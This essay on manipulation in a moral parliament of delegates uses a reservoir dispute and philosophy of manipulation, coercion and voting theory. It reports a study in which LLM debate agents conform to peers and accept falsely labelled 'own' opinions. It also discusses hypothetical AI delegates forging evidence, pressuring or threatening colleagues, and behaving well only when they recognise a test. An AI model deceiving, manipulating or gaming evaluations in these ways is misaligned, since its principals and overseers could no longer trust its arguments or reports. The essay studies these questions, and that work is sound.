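Batra and colleagues conclude that agents in a debate often write their reasoning to elaborate a decision they have already made. This counts against using a delegate's written explanation to find out why it changed its mind, but it doesn't prove that the delegate ignored the reasons it was given. A judge may likewise decide a case while reading the briefs and write her opinion afterwards. The forced answer shows that the change came early, but not whether the model weighed the argument or copied its peers.

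Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the content mattered. They showed agents either their peers' final answers without the reasoning, or the reasoning without the line stating the answer. They then measured how much each version changed the odds of an agent giving a disagreeing peer's answer rather than repeating its own. For Qwen, the bare answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, the reasoning by about 3.7, and the full message by about 7. On questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the two separate effects in all three models.

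Agents that only counted votes would not behave like this. But the reasoning usually reveals which answer a peer favours, even without the final line, and a long, confident message may persuade agents even if its reasoning is poor. A better test would give agents sound and unsound reasoning of the same length and tone, and check whether the sound reasoning persuaded them more.

The labels on a message also affected agents' answers. In one experiment, Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In another, they swapped the labels on two responses, so that an agent saw a peer's text labelled as its own earlier opinion. The table converts their results into multiples of the odds that the agent would choose the answer the text supports.

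| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Peer's text labelled as the agent's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Same text moved to another place in the prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Paying attention to a speaker's track record is reasonable on factual questions, where a reliable source is more likely to be right. It is harder to say what a strong record would be on whether the dead have claims on the living, because no one can check the answers. A speaker labeled as having a strong record might influence other delegates without giving them a better reason.

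The effect of the "own opinion" label is the study's best candidate for influence that bypasses reason, because an argument is no sounder when the listener wrote it. An agent may be sensible to trust a conclusion it remembers working out, but here the label was false and the agents relied on it anyway. Anyone who could edit a delegate's notes could therefore change its position without offering a new argument, and the delegate might never notice. The same tendency could protect a delegate whose notes are accurate, by giving extra weight to its starting position.

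### Agreement and shared errors

Debate made the agents only slightly more accurate, which suggests that they were not mostly responding to good reasons. Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with a simple majority vote before it, on questions with non-numerical reference answers. Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma.

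A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters don't all make the same ones. Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent voters three agents are worth with the formula

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where they initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

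When three agents began a debate split two to one and ended it unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

These agents were copies of one small model, and none represented anybody. Delegates instructed to defend different values may hold out for longer, and larger models may be better at telling good arguments from bad. For some of the moral questions, "wrong" means only that the agents disagreed with a label written by another AI model, and no independent human annotators checked those labels. But the convergence doesn't depend on the labels. After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection. If AI delegates behaved the same way, a small group such as the 25 consent delegates could lose its seats to the larger blocs even if nobody tried to manipulate it.

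## Deception, slanted framing and exploited biases

If a delegate forges parish records to show that the graves are empty, the forgery works only if the ancestor delegates read the records and infer that the water would cover nobody's ancestors. The forgery therefore relies on their reason rather than bypassing it. They reason correctly, but from a false premise. For this reason, some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a false belief or some other faulty state of mind.

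Robert Goodin proposed an early version in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). He asked whether an attempt at influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will". *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) explains the putative will as the decision the target would have made without interference. The forged records meet both conditions. But honest persuaders also change what people were going to do, so in a debate the second condition hardly helps to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and the judgment has to rest on whether there was deception.

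Noggle doubts that all manipulators deceive. One of his examples is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover hints that one candidate, Barry Goldwater, would probably start a nuclear war. People often cite the ad as a textbook case of manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

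### Belief, desire and emotion

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives a broader account of trickery that covers desires and emotions as well as beliefs. It compares all three to levers, each with an ideal setting. On this account, you act manipulatively if you try to move someone's levers away from what you think are the ideal settings for that person, whether or not you succeed.

| Ideal | Noggle's example of a violation | A reservoir version |
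|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are true | A swindler posing as a police officer persuades a woman to withdraw her savings | Forged records show that the graves are empty |
| People attend to the facts that matter, and only to those | A charity doesn't mention that most donations pay for overheads | A delegate fills the afternoon with the history of the church roof |
| Desires match what people think they have most reason to do | Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread | A delegate keeps mentioning dinner so that hungry colleagues will stop arguing and vote |
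| Emotions fit the situation | Paul makes Peter angry with Mary for cancelling a picnic, when only sadness is called for | A delegate stirs up anger at villagers who have merely declined to move |
| Emotions draw attention to what matters | Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, so that he can bully her into visiting his family for the holidays | A delegate mentions a rival's possible dismissal just before the vote |

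The same methods are innocent if the speaker is trying to move the levers towards their ideal settings. Noggle imagines someone vividly describing starving children to make a listener care about them as much as the speaker thinks he should. The description works through feeling, but Noggle considers it a kind of counselling. The graveyard speech is also innocent if the speaker believed that horror is the right response to a flooded grave. That judgment doesn't require settling whether the dead have claims on the living.

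Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". This description fits the forged records, but Noggle points out that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. In a story he repeats, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway.

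Anne Barnhill adds a condition about self-interest. She defines manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically against their own interests, or probably are in the present case. For a delegate, those interests are presumably the principal's. Suppose a welfare delegate falsely tells the ancestor delegates that it has the votes to flood the valley, and they accept the small dam out of fear. Their principals prefer the dam to the lottery, so they benefit from the lie. It may still count as manipulation, because such lies usually hurt the people who believe them. But a parliament that banned only harmful tricks would have to decide what is good for each principal, even when the principal is a moral theory.

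### Nine families in ten

A speaker can also slant a message without saying anything false. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate than if told it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two descriptions contain the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a surgeon who thinks the operation is best manipulates patients by choosing the description that makes them agree.

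Suppose the small dam would displace four of the valley's 40 households. A delegate who supports it says that nine families in ten will keep their homes, and an opponent says that one in ten will lose theirs. Any delegate can work out one figure from the other, so it is hard to call either speaker deceptive. On Noggle's account, a speaker still manipulates the others if it picks a figure to make them give the displaced families more or less attention than it thinks those families deserve.

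The usual defence of slanted framing is that some frame is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention survival or death, and even one who mentions both has to put one first. The encyclopedia contains a counterexample in which Jones is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway car, where he is bound to bump into other passengers. He notices a rival for the same job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for using it to get rid of his rival.

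The reply refutes the defence as a general excuse. But it doesn't show that the surgeon has done anything wrong, because Jones could have stood still, while the surgeon has to use some wording. The surgeon can choose the wording that best helps patients understand the risk, which will often mean giving both figures.

The political scientist William Riker defended agenda-setting on similar grounds. He described an aviation club chairman who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the planes he preferred. No order of votes would have been neutral, so Riker thought it odd to expect the chairman to act against his own preference. Noggle finds this argument less compelling when Riker applies it to electoral boundaries. There may be no uniquely correct way to draw a district, but some ways represent voters more fairly than others. Similarly, some descriptions of a dam are fairer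 than others, even if none is uniquely correct.

In open debate, an opponent can quickly supply the framing that a speaker left out. Private lobbying removes this protection. Noggle reports William Gorton's worry about "microtargeting", in which campaigns use data to tailor political messages to small groups. Journalists and fact-checkers don't have time to follow every version, so a misleading one can easily escape notice. Similarly, a welfare delegate could tell the consent delegates about the nine families and tell the ancestor delegates only about the graves that would stay dry.

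### Whatever works

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that many manipulators have no wish to make their targets go wrong. A school cafeteria manager who gives the healthy dishes the best spots doesn't need pupils to choose badly or for bad reasons. In another of his examples, a politician makes sexist remarks to enrage the opposition, expecting their anger to put off undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so the politician hasn't tried to give the opposition an inappropriate emotion. A different politician, much like Gorin's candidate Green, wins an election with good arguments for a cause she doesn't care about. Klenk thinks all three are manipulators. (He also argues that trickery cannot explain emotional blackmail or peer pressure, which work by making refusal unpleasant.)

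Klenk instead faults manipulators for not caring whether their methods reveal reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can. An honest persuader would drop a method on finding that it revealed no reasons, but a manipulator would carry on. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

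A delegate can meet this standard even if it very much wants to win and has no sympathy for the other side's goals, as long as it would abandon an argument that it discovered to be bad. Klenk similarly says that a marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating the people who read it, even if the marketer doesn't care about them.

Klenk adds a second condition, that the chosen method would actually reveal reasons. His example is someone who can influence the perfectly logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons, so this person could never fail the first condition, however careless they were. But proofs also meet the second condition, so adding it doesn't help. Read literally, the second condition would also count any honest person who offered a bad argument as a manipulator, which doesn't fit the idea that manipulation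 is a lack of care. The first condition captures that idea much better.

In *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) adds carelessness to the trickery account. In one example, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup, which contains butter, is suitable for vegans, without knowing or caring whether it is. The waiter didn't intend to deceive anyone but made no effort to avoid doing so, and Dunstan counts this as manipulation.

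Carelessness may be easier to test in AI delegates than in people. Klenk suggests using causal models to study what an influencer would have done if a method had not revealed reasons. With an AI delegate, one could rerun the same debate with a listener that bad arguments sway more easily than good ones, and see whether the delegate changes its approach. The test would fail if the delegate recognised it and behaved well because it was being tested.

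### Whose standard?

If manipulators offer bad reasons, we need a standard for which reasons are bad. Noggle uses the speaker's own standard. He argues that manipulation should parallel lying, and a person who says something she believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation, and they know what they consider true and relevant but may not know what really is. Dunstan adds that, by an objective standard, scholars who once honestly taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids were manipulating them.

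Judging manipulation by the speaker's own standard also has awkward results. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, though he thinks this might be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be racist. Jason Hanna, who favours an objective standard, gives the example of a cult leader who uses the usual recruiting tactics because he sincerely believes they help people see the truth.

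Dunstan replies that some of these tactics are insincere whatever the leader believes about his doctrine. "Love bombing" a newcomer means showing more affection than one feels, so recruits are wrong about the affection even if the doctrine is true. An ancestor delegate who sincerely believes in duties to the dead would also be manipulating the others if it faked its tears. The reply is good, but it doesn't cover a leader whose affection is real and whose arguments are terrible.

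A message with several authors also raises a practical difficulty. Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement and may disagree about whether its reasons are any good. The 40 welfare delegates could have the same problem with a speech they wrote together.

An objective standard avoids this problem, but a moral parliament can apply it only to claims it can check, such as whether the graves are empty, and not to moral claims, such as whether flooding them would wrong the dead.

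### Three speeches

The choice of standard matters most when a speaker's honesty and the quality of the argument come apart. Suppose the reservoir parliament hears three speeches:

- A consent delegate says that the large dam will probably burst, because every dam it has read about in the news did. It believes this, and hasn't noticed that newspapers seldom report on dams that hold.
- A welfare delegate reads out an engineer's argument that the small dam would fill with silt within thirty years. The delegate thinks the argument is worthless but hopes it will scare the others away from the compromise. In fact, the engineer is right.
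- Another welfare delegate says that wardens counted only three visitors to the graveyard last year. This is true, but the delegate deliberately leaves out the landslide that closed the road for ten months.

| Speech | Speaker's standard | Objective standard | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting dams | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Silt | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
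| Graveyard visitors | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The speech about visitors fails every test, yet a fact-checker who looked only at the delegate's words would find no error, so a rule against false statements wouldn't prohibit it. Requiring delegates to disclose everything might not help either, because the delegate could hide the landslide in 400 pages of wardens' reports. Noggle reports that the political theorist Andrew Sabl has described politicians doing something similar when they release a huge amount of information and then offer a biased summary to make sense of it.

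The silt speech leaves the other delegates better informed, so their principals may have no complaint about the result, but they can still object to how it came about. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) makes this point with Shakespeare's *Othello*, in which Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Even if she had been, Othello could have objected to the way Iago led him to believe it. If the welfare delegate had known that the engineer was right and used the argument only to win, the speech would not count as manipulation under Noggle's account. Under Klenk's, it would still count unless the delegate would have refused to use a worthless argument.

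The speech about bursting dams may be the most troubling for principals, because they could lose seats even though nobody acted in bad faith. The speech is manipulation under an objective standard, but calling it that doesn't help much, since the speaker couldn't have known it was breaking a rule. The principals need another delegate who can explain what is wrong with the argument.

The speaker's standard would be hard to enforce in any case. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into getting angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle therefore recommends encouraging people to feel guilty about their own manipulation rather than blaming or punishing them for it. This is reasonable advice for friends and families, but a parliament can hardly rely on guilt when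 its delegates have a strong incentive to win.

### Must advocates be sincere?

Keith Dowding, in *Power and persuasion* (2016), sets out conditions under which persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative. Persuaders must offer the reasons that convinced them and intend to find the truth with their listeners or, in some contexts, to reach agreement. Noggle explains that a later paper by Dowding extends this to emotions, which must be genuine and have the same cause in speaker and listener. A politician breaks this rule by fearing immigrants because they might vote for the other party but telling voters to fear them as criminals.

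Dowding admits that perhaps no actual deliberation fully meets these conditions. Many delegates in a moral parliament would break them just by doing their job. A welfare delegate won't convince the ancestor delegates by talking about water bills. It has a better chance if it argues that their ancestors would have wanted the city's children to have clean water, even though it doesn't think the wishes of the dead matter. Dowding also expects persuaders to change their own minds if the other side has better arguments, but a delegate with fixed values can change its mind only about facts.

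Dowding offers these conditions as sufficient to rule out manipulation, not as necessary for honest persuasion, so someone can fail them without being a manipulator. Nathaniel Klemp, whom Noggle also discusses, places "strategic persuasion" between manipulation and ideal deliberation, and considers it legitimate but less desirable than the ideal. Most of what delegates say to one another is probably strategic persuasion.

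Delegates also have a defence that ordinary speakers lack, because everybody knows whom they represent. When a welfare delegate praises the reservoir, its listeners know that this is its job and have no reason to think it is reporting a private belief. The speech therefore doesn't deceive them if the delegate has doubts, or if it is an AI agent with no private view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that manipulation may not be wrong at all when it takes the form of trickery in a game or a play that works on the audience's emotions.

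But declaring an interest removes only the deception about the speaker's own convictions. Forged records can still deceive listeners. The declaration also gives limited protection against selective truth, because listeners who know that an advocate has left something out may not be able to guess that it was a landslide. A frame may also still influence listeners who know why the speaker chose it. The exemption should therefore cover a delegate's choice of side and arguments, but not false evidence or omissions that the other delegates cannot discover.

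A rule that delegates may use only premises they accept would go too far in the other direction. Political philosophers have a name for arguing from premises one rejects: John Rawls called it "reasoning from conjecture". Schwartzman develops the idea as a way for political liberals to reason from within the views of people who do not share their liberalism, and answers the objection that this is insincere. A delegate can avoid the worst of the problem by stating its position openly. The welfare delegate might say that it sees no duties to the dead, but that the ancestor delegates' own tradition allows families to move a grave with the proper rites. It has then asserted only that the conclusion follows from their view, which it may sincerely believe. (Whether such arguments respect the listener's values is a separate question.)

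A better sincerity rule would apply only to what the delegate asserts. The delegate may argue from a value it rejects if it doesn't pretend to share that value, but it must believe its factual claims and believe that the conclusion follows. Under this rule, the welfare delegate could not use the argument about rites if it knew that the tradition forbids moving any grave more than a century old.

Even this narrower rule depends on what a delegate believes, which others may be unable to check. Chrisman's *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* distinguishes discursive integrity from sincerity and argues that efforts to repair political debate should not ignore discursive integrity. In a moral parliament, integrity might mean that delegates have to stand by their claims in front of every audience. If a delegate told the ancestor side that rites make it acceptable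 to move a grave, but told the consent side that nothing could, it would have to withdraw one of the claims. Anyone with a full transcript could spot the contradiction without knowing what the delegate believed, but a delegate that told everyone the same half-truth about the graveyard's three visitors would pass this test.

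## Pressure, threats and trades

A delegate can be honest and still wear its colleagues down. Suppose a welfare delegate follows an ancestor delegate from room to room, asking for its vote and sighing at every refusal. On the third evening, the ancestor delegate agrees to back the reservoir just to be left alone. Nobody has deceived it, and it still thinks the flooding would wrong the dead.

Some philosophers would call this manipulation because they regard some manipulation as pressure short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), in which a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult. Joel Feinberg similarly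 imagined a spectrum of force from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation towards the gentler end.

Marcia Baron looks instead at the character of the person applying pressure. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, both in how someone tries to influence others and in how much. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. The encyclopedia objects that someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is also excessive, but hardly manipulative. A delegate who did this in a parliament might just be diligent.

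### Pressure on votes and pressure on values

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence becomes manipulative when it mainly aims to engineer someone's assent by putting pressure on their motives, rather than to convince them in good faith. Bargaining comes uncomfortably close to this. When the welfare delegates promised to protect an older burial ground in return for a vote on the reservoir, they weren't trying to convince anyone that flooding graves is acceptable.

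What makes the promise legitimate is that it pays the right party. People who honour their ancestors get a protected burial ground, which they value, in exchange for the vote. When a delegate gives in to nagging, its principal loses the vote and gets nothing, while the delegate gets a quiet evening. A parliament can therefore allow pressure that works through outcomes the principals care about, and forbid pressure that works through a delegate's comfort, reputation or job. (Imaginary delegates have no evenings to ruin, so only real ones need the second rule.)

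Pressure that changes a delegate's values is more dangerous than pressure that changes its vote. A delegate that has been nagged into one bad vote still knows what its principals want and can do better on the next motion. But if its colleagues laugh whenever it mentions the dead, it may become embarrassed by its own view and give it up. AI delegates may give way merely because they are outnumbered. No concession could make up for the loss of a delegate's values as the burial ground made up for a vote, because the delegate would no longer hold the values it needs to judge whether the trade was fair.

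### Offers, threats and the dry valley

Bargaining can also involve threats. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline for judging whether someone is worse or better off. Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing today. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

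Suppose the welfare delegates tell their opponents, "Support the small dam, or we'll vote to flood the valley." The opponents rate the untouched valley 1, the small dam 0.8 and the lottery 0.6. If the baseline is the lottery, refusing leaves them no worse off and accepting leaves them 0.2 better off, so they have received an offer. If the baseline is the valley as it stands today, this looks like a threat, because refusing leaves them 0.4 worse off and even accepting leaves them 0.2 worse off.

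The moral baseline can't settle the matter because the delegates disagree about morality. The ancestor delegates think the dead are owed dry graves. The welfare delegates think the city is owed cheap water, and could complain that their opponents are threatening to withhold it. If each side used the baseline it preferred, as Nozick suggested, the same deal could be a threat to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer holds that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That is sensible, but the parliament would still have to choose which baseline to use.

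A great deal depends on it, because the baseline is also the disagreement point in the bargaining formula. Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested the lottery, each theory's worst outcome, and the life of a typical person, who is kind to her family, cheats a little on her taxes and doesn't murder anyone. The closest thing to the typical life here is probably the status quo. With the original weights of 40 and 60, the formula gives these results:

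| What happens if talks fail | Worth to the welfare side | Worth to the opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the two sides' favourites | 0.4 | 0.6 | Small dam |
| Each side counts failure as its worst outcome | 0 | 0 | Small dam |
| The valley stays as it is | 0 | 1 | No dam |
| The valley goes under water | 1 | 0 | Large reservoir |

In the last two rows, one side already has everything it wants, so it has no reason to agree to anything else.

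One baseline that takes no position on the dead is how each delegate would vote, given its principals' values, if bargaining were impossible. The welfare delegates would vote to flood the valley anyway, so their proposal is an offer. But if they also said they would vote to dig up the older burial ground unless the ancestor delegates gave in, that would be a threat. Digging it up would cost money and help nobody, so their only reason to do it would be leverage. The test has to use the principals' values rather than the delegate's past conduct. Otherwise, a delegate could copy Nozick's slave owner by voting against burial grounds every week and then demanding concessions in return for stopping.

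*Notes to Coercion* also describes a much stricter view, under which Smith coerces Jones if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee. By this standard, the offer of the small dam and most vote trades would also be coercive, which makes the view a poor guide for a body that exists to bargain.

The no-bargaining test may also be too permissive. Delegates who sincerely want others to suffer would pass it, since they would vote for suffering anyway. The test could also miss what David Zimmerman called a coercive offer. In Kiener's example, someone offers a person a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. The welfare delegates could do something similar by rewarding everyone else for not dealing with the 25 consent delegates, and then offering those 25 terrible terms.

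### The ban on blackmail

Bostrom's ban, which he admitted was not fully specified, covers "blackmail etc.", where "etc." presumably means other threats. Blackmail alone is hard to define, because the blackmailer may threaten to do something proper. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Using the threat to extract an unrelated favour is illegitimate, even though reporting the crimes would be legitimate.

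Suppose an ancestor delegate discovers that a welfare delegate forged the parish records, and promises to keep quiet if the welfare delegate gives it a vote in return. Without bargaining, the ancestor delegate would have exposed the forgery, so by the test above its silence is an offer. Both delegates may be happy with the deal, but it harms everyone else, who will go on relying on false records. A ban on threats wouldn't cover this, so the parliament would need a separate rule against selling silence.

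The voting rule also affects how much a delegate can gain by making threats. One participant in the 2014 thread took up Yudkowsky's worry that delegates might threaten to vote against something vital. Under majority rule, a single delegate's threat has no force if the margin is wide. Under proportional chances voting, every vote changes the odds, so the lottery that gives small groups a say also makes their threats effective.

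### Buying a change of mind

The same thread contains the proposal, mentioned earlier, that delegates trade small changes to their own utility functions, which score how good each outcome is. Suppose a welfare delegate badly wants a clinic on the site of a disused chapel, which an ancestor delegate mildly opposes. The ancestor delegate badly wants a new road to avoid a burial mound, and the welfare delegate mildly prefers the shorter route through it. In an ordinary trade, both promise to vote for the clinic and the longer road. Under the proposal, the ancestor delegate would make itself slightly prefer the clinic, and the welfare delegate would make itself slightly prefer the longer road. Both would then cast the same votes as in the ordinary trade, but out of preference rather than to keep a promise.

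The ancestor delegate has traded a change in its own values for the mound's safety, much as someone might take a pill to enjoy opera in return for a friend's taking one to enjoy football. This differs from bargaining in the usual sense, which leaves each side's values alone. It also differs from ordinary persuasion. Keeping the mound safe gives the delegate a good reason to make itself like the clinic, but it has learned nothing about clinics or chapels that would justify liking the clinic more.

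The offer is not clearly manipulation either. Both delegates know what they are doing, and either could refuse. Klenk faults influence that is careless about revealing reasons, but it is unclear whether that applies here, because the offer reveals a reason to change one's values without revealing a reason to hold the new ones.

Trading values can cause practical problems in later decisions. The participant who made the proposal suspected that any change general enough to count as a change of values would affect more than one issue, and worried about slippery slopes. If the parliament next considers turning another chapel into a school, a delegate that traded its values may not object, though it would have if it had traded only its vote. Later trades also start from the altered values, so a delegate that agrees to care 10% less about graves in each of seven trades ends up caring less than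 half as much as its principals do, even if every trade looked fair at the time.

The proposal requires delegates to return to their original values after the vote. With that safeguard, and with all the motions settled in one round, the scheme is close to an elaborate form of vote trading. Without it, delegates could trade away the values they need to recognise a bad deal, and their principals would gain no obvious benefit that an enforceable exchange of votes wouldn't also provide.

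### Whoever sets the agenda

Some tactics change the outcome without changing what any delegate believes, values or prefers. William Riker called them "heresthetic" and described them as "structuring the world so you can win". Noggle compares them to traps, which close off options, whereas a trick gets someone to choose badly among options that remain open.

Suppose the parliament has settled on a small dam and must choose between a northern, a middle and a southern site:

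| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 welfare | North | Middle | South |
| 35 ancestor | Middle | South | North |
| 25 consent | South | North | Middle |

In head-to-head votes, north beats middle by 65 to 35, middle beats south by 75 to 25, and south beats north by 60 to 40. If the chair puts two sites to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third will win. A chair who wants the southern site only has to hold it back until the second vote. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a moral parliament can produce cycles like this one, and consider them a major theoretical defect.

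Bostrom didn't define the agenda rule. Newberry and Ord suggest setting motions by common sense, but common sense doesn't determine which site a chair should hold back. Putting all three sites on one ballot would remove the problem of order. Someone would still have to decide what goes on the ballot, but Newberry and Ord let delegates introduce their own options, which makes it harder for a chair to leave out a good compromise.

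Delegates can also abuse that freedom. Noggle mentions wrecking amendments, which make a proposal so unappealing that its supporters vote it down. A welfare delegate who preferred the large reservoir might amend the small-dam proposal to include a car park on the graves. If delegates can add options but cannot change each other's, the original small-dam proposal stays on the ballot.

### Voting against one's own preferences

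In voting theory, "manipulation" has a technical meaning. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use it for misreporting one's preferences to get a better result, and note that this may not be manipulative in the ordinary sense. In their example, three voters choose between a, b and c, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. The first votes for a and the second for b. The third likes c best, then b, then a. If she voted honestly for c, the three-way tie would go to a, so she votes for b instead, and b wins.

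The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how hard it is to prevent strategic voting. Suppose there are at least three options, voters can rank them in any order, and the voting rule always picks one winner without using chance. Then, unless one fixed voter always gets her favourite or some option can never win, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences.

Gibbard later proved that few voting rules that use chance never reward voters for misreporting their preferences. One of them is to draw a single ballot at random, which is how proportional chances voting works. Under this rule, a delegate that cannot bargain has no reason to lie on its ballot.

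Bargaining restores the incentive to lie. If the welfare side claimed that the small dam was worth only 0.4 to it instead of 0.5, the bargaining formula would select a package with a 90% chance of the small dam and a 10% chance of flooding. That package is worth 0.55 by the welfare side's true ratings, so it gains by lying. Someone in the 2014 thread expected all rational delegates to exaggerate in this way, and another participant replied that one could decree that they "wear their true utility functions on their sleeves". Newberry and Ord similarly point out that one can stipulate such problems away for imaginary delegates. A real parliament doesn't have that option and could only forbid lying and hope to detect it.

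Strategic voting is less clearly wrong. Delegates who do it misreport their preferences in the vote rather than deceive another delegate, and Conitzer and Walsh cite theorists who think supporters of democracy needn't worry about it. Conitzer and Walsh also give reasons to worry. The best one, at least for a moral parliament, is that well-informed voters can cast more effective votes than others. Two sets of values with equal weight could then have unequal influence because one has a delegate who is better at voting strategically.

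### One definition or several

The word "manipulation" now covers forged records, relentless nagging, a well-timed motion and a tactical ballot. Someone drafting a rule for delegates can set the last two aside as problems with the voting procedure. A ban on tactical voting would forbid something that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, voters sometimes have reason to do under most voting rules. That leaves trickery and pressure, which don't obviously have much in common.

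The simplest solution is to join them with an "or". Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and several philosophers have followed his approach. Critics usually object that this doesn't explain why the two belong together. A drafter can accept this gap, even though it matters to philosophers. The rule would have two clauses, which the delegates could argue about separately.

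According to Noggle's "mistake account" in *Manipulation* (2025), a manipulator influences people by getting them to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement (akrasia). Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works this way. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have reasonably decided that the peace is worth it.

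The account works better for delegates than for parents if one judges mistakes by the principal's values. The ancestor delegate that gave in on the third evening made a mistake by that standard, because its principals gained nothing from its peace and quiet. A delegate that accepts a good vote trade makes no mistake, so a drafter could use the account to separate pressure from bargaining. The account is much less useful for value shifts, because counting every departure from the principal's present values as a mistake would treat a sound argument like a trick.

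Others doubt that any definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and the inhibition of rational deliberation, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Cohen (2025) develops this into a cluster view, on which an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest cases. The relevant features include exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, hiding the influence and having effects the person doesn't want. Cohen also thinks much manipulation is harmless, such as soothing somebody's insecurities to make a conversation easier. The dispute continues, and the Journal of Practical Ethics has since accepted papers from both Noggle and Cohen, each with a reply to the other.

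If the cluster view is right, a flat ban on manipulation would be a mistake, because it would have no clear boundary and would prohibit a kind word to a nervous delegate. The parliament would need a judge with no stake in the reservoir to weigh the features of each case, and delegates couldn't always predict the ruling.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein also doubts that a single definition can cover everything, but he thinks the law can act without one. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and says an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. This seems the most practical approach for a parliament too. A drafter could ban forged evidence, threats to do things that a delegate's own principals have no reason to want, and penalties aimed at a delegate personally, without deciding whether these have anything essential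 in common. Delegates will then look for tactics that aren't on the list, so a welfare delegate forbidden to follow its colleagues from room to room may start sending them letters instead.

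## Arguments that start from the listener's own values

A list of forbidden tactics will always have gaps, so a drafter might instead describe the persuasion that a parliament allows. Under one proposal, an argument is legitimate if it shows a delegate what its own values already imply. Reminding a welfare delegate that living relatives will grieve passes this test because the delegate already cares about grief, but telling it that graves matter even when nobody grieves fails. Unlike several definitions of manipulation, this test can separate the two cases without settling whether the dead have claims on the living.

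### Reasons the listener already has

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar idea in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by sound deliberation from what already motivates her, including her desires, loyalties and projects. One of his examples is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family wants him to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family may still insist that he has a reason to enlist, but Williams thought such claims were false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

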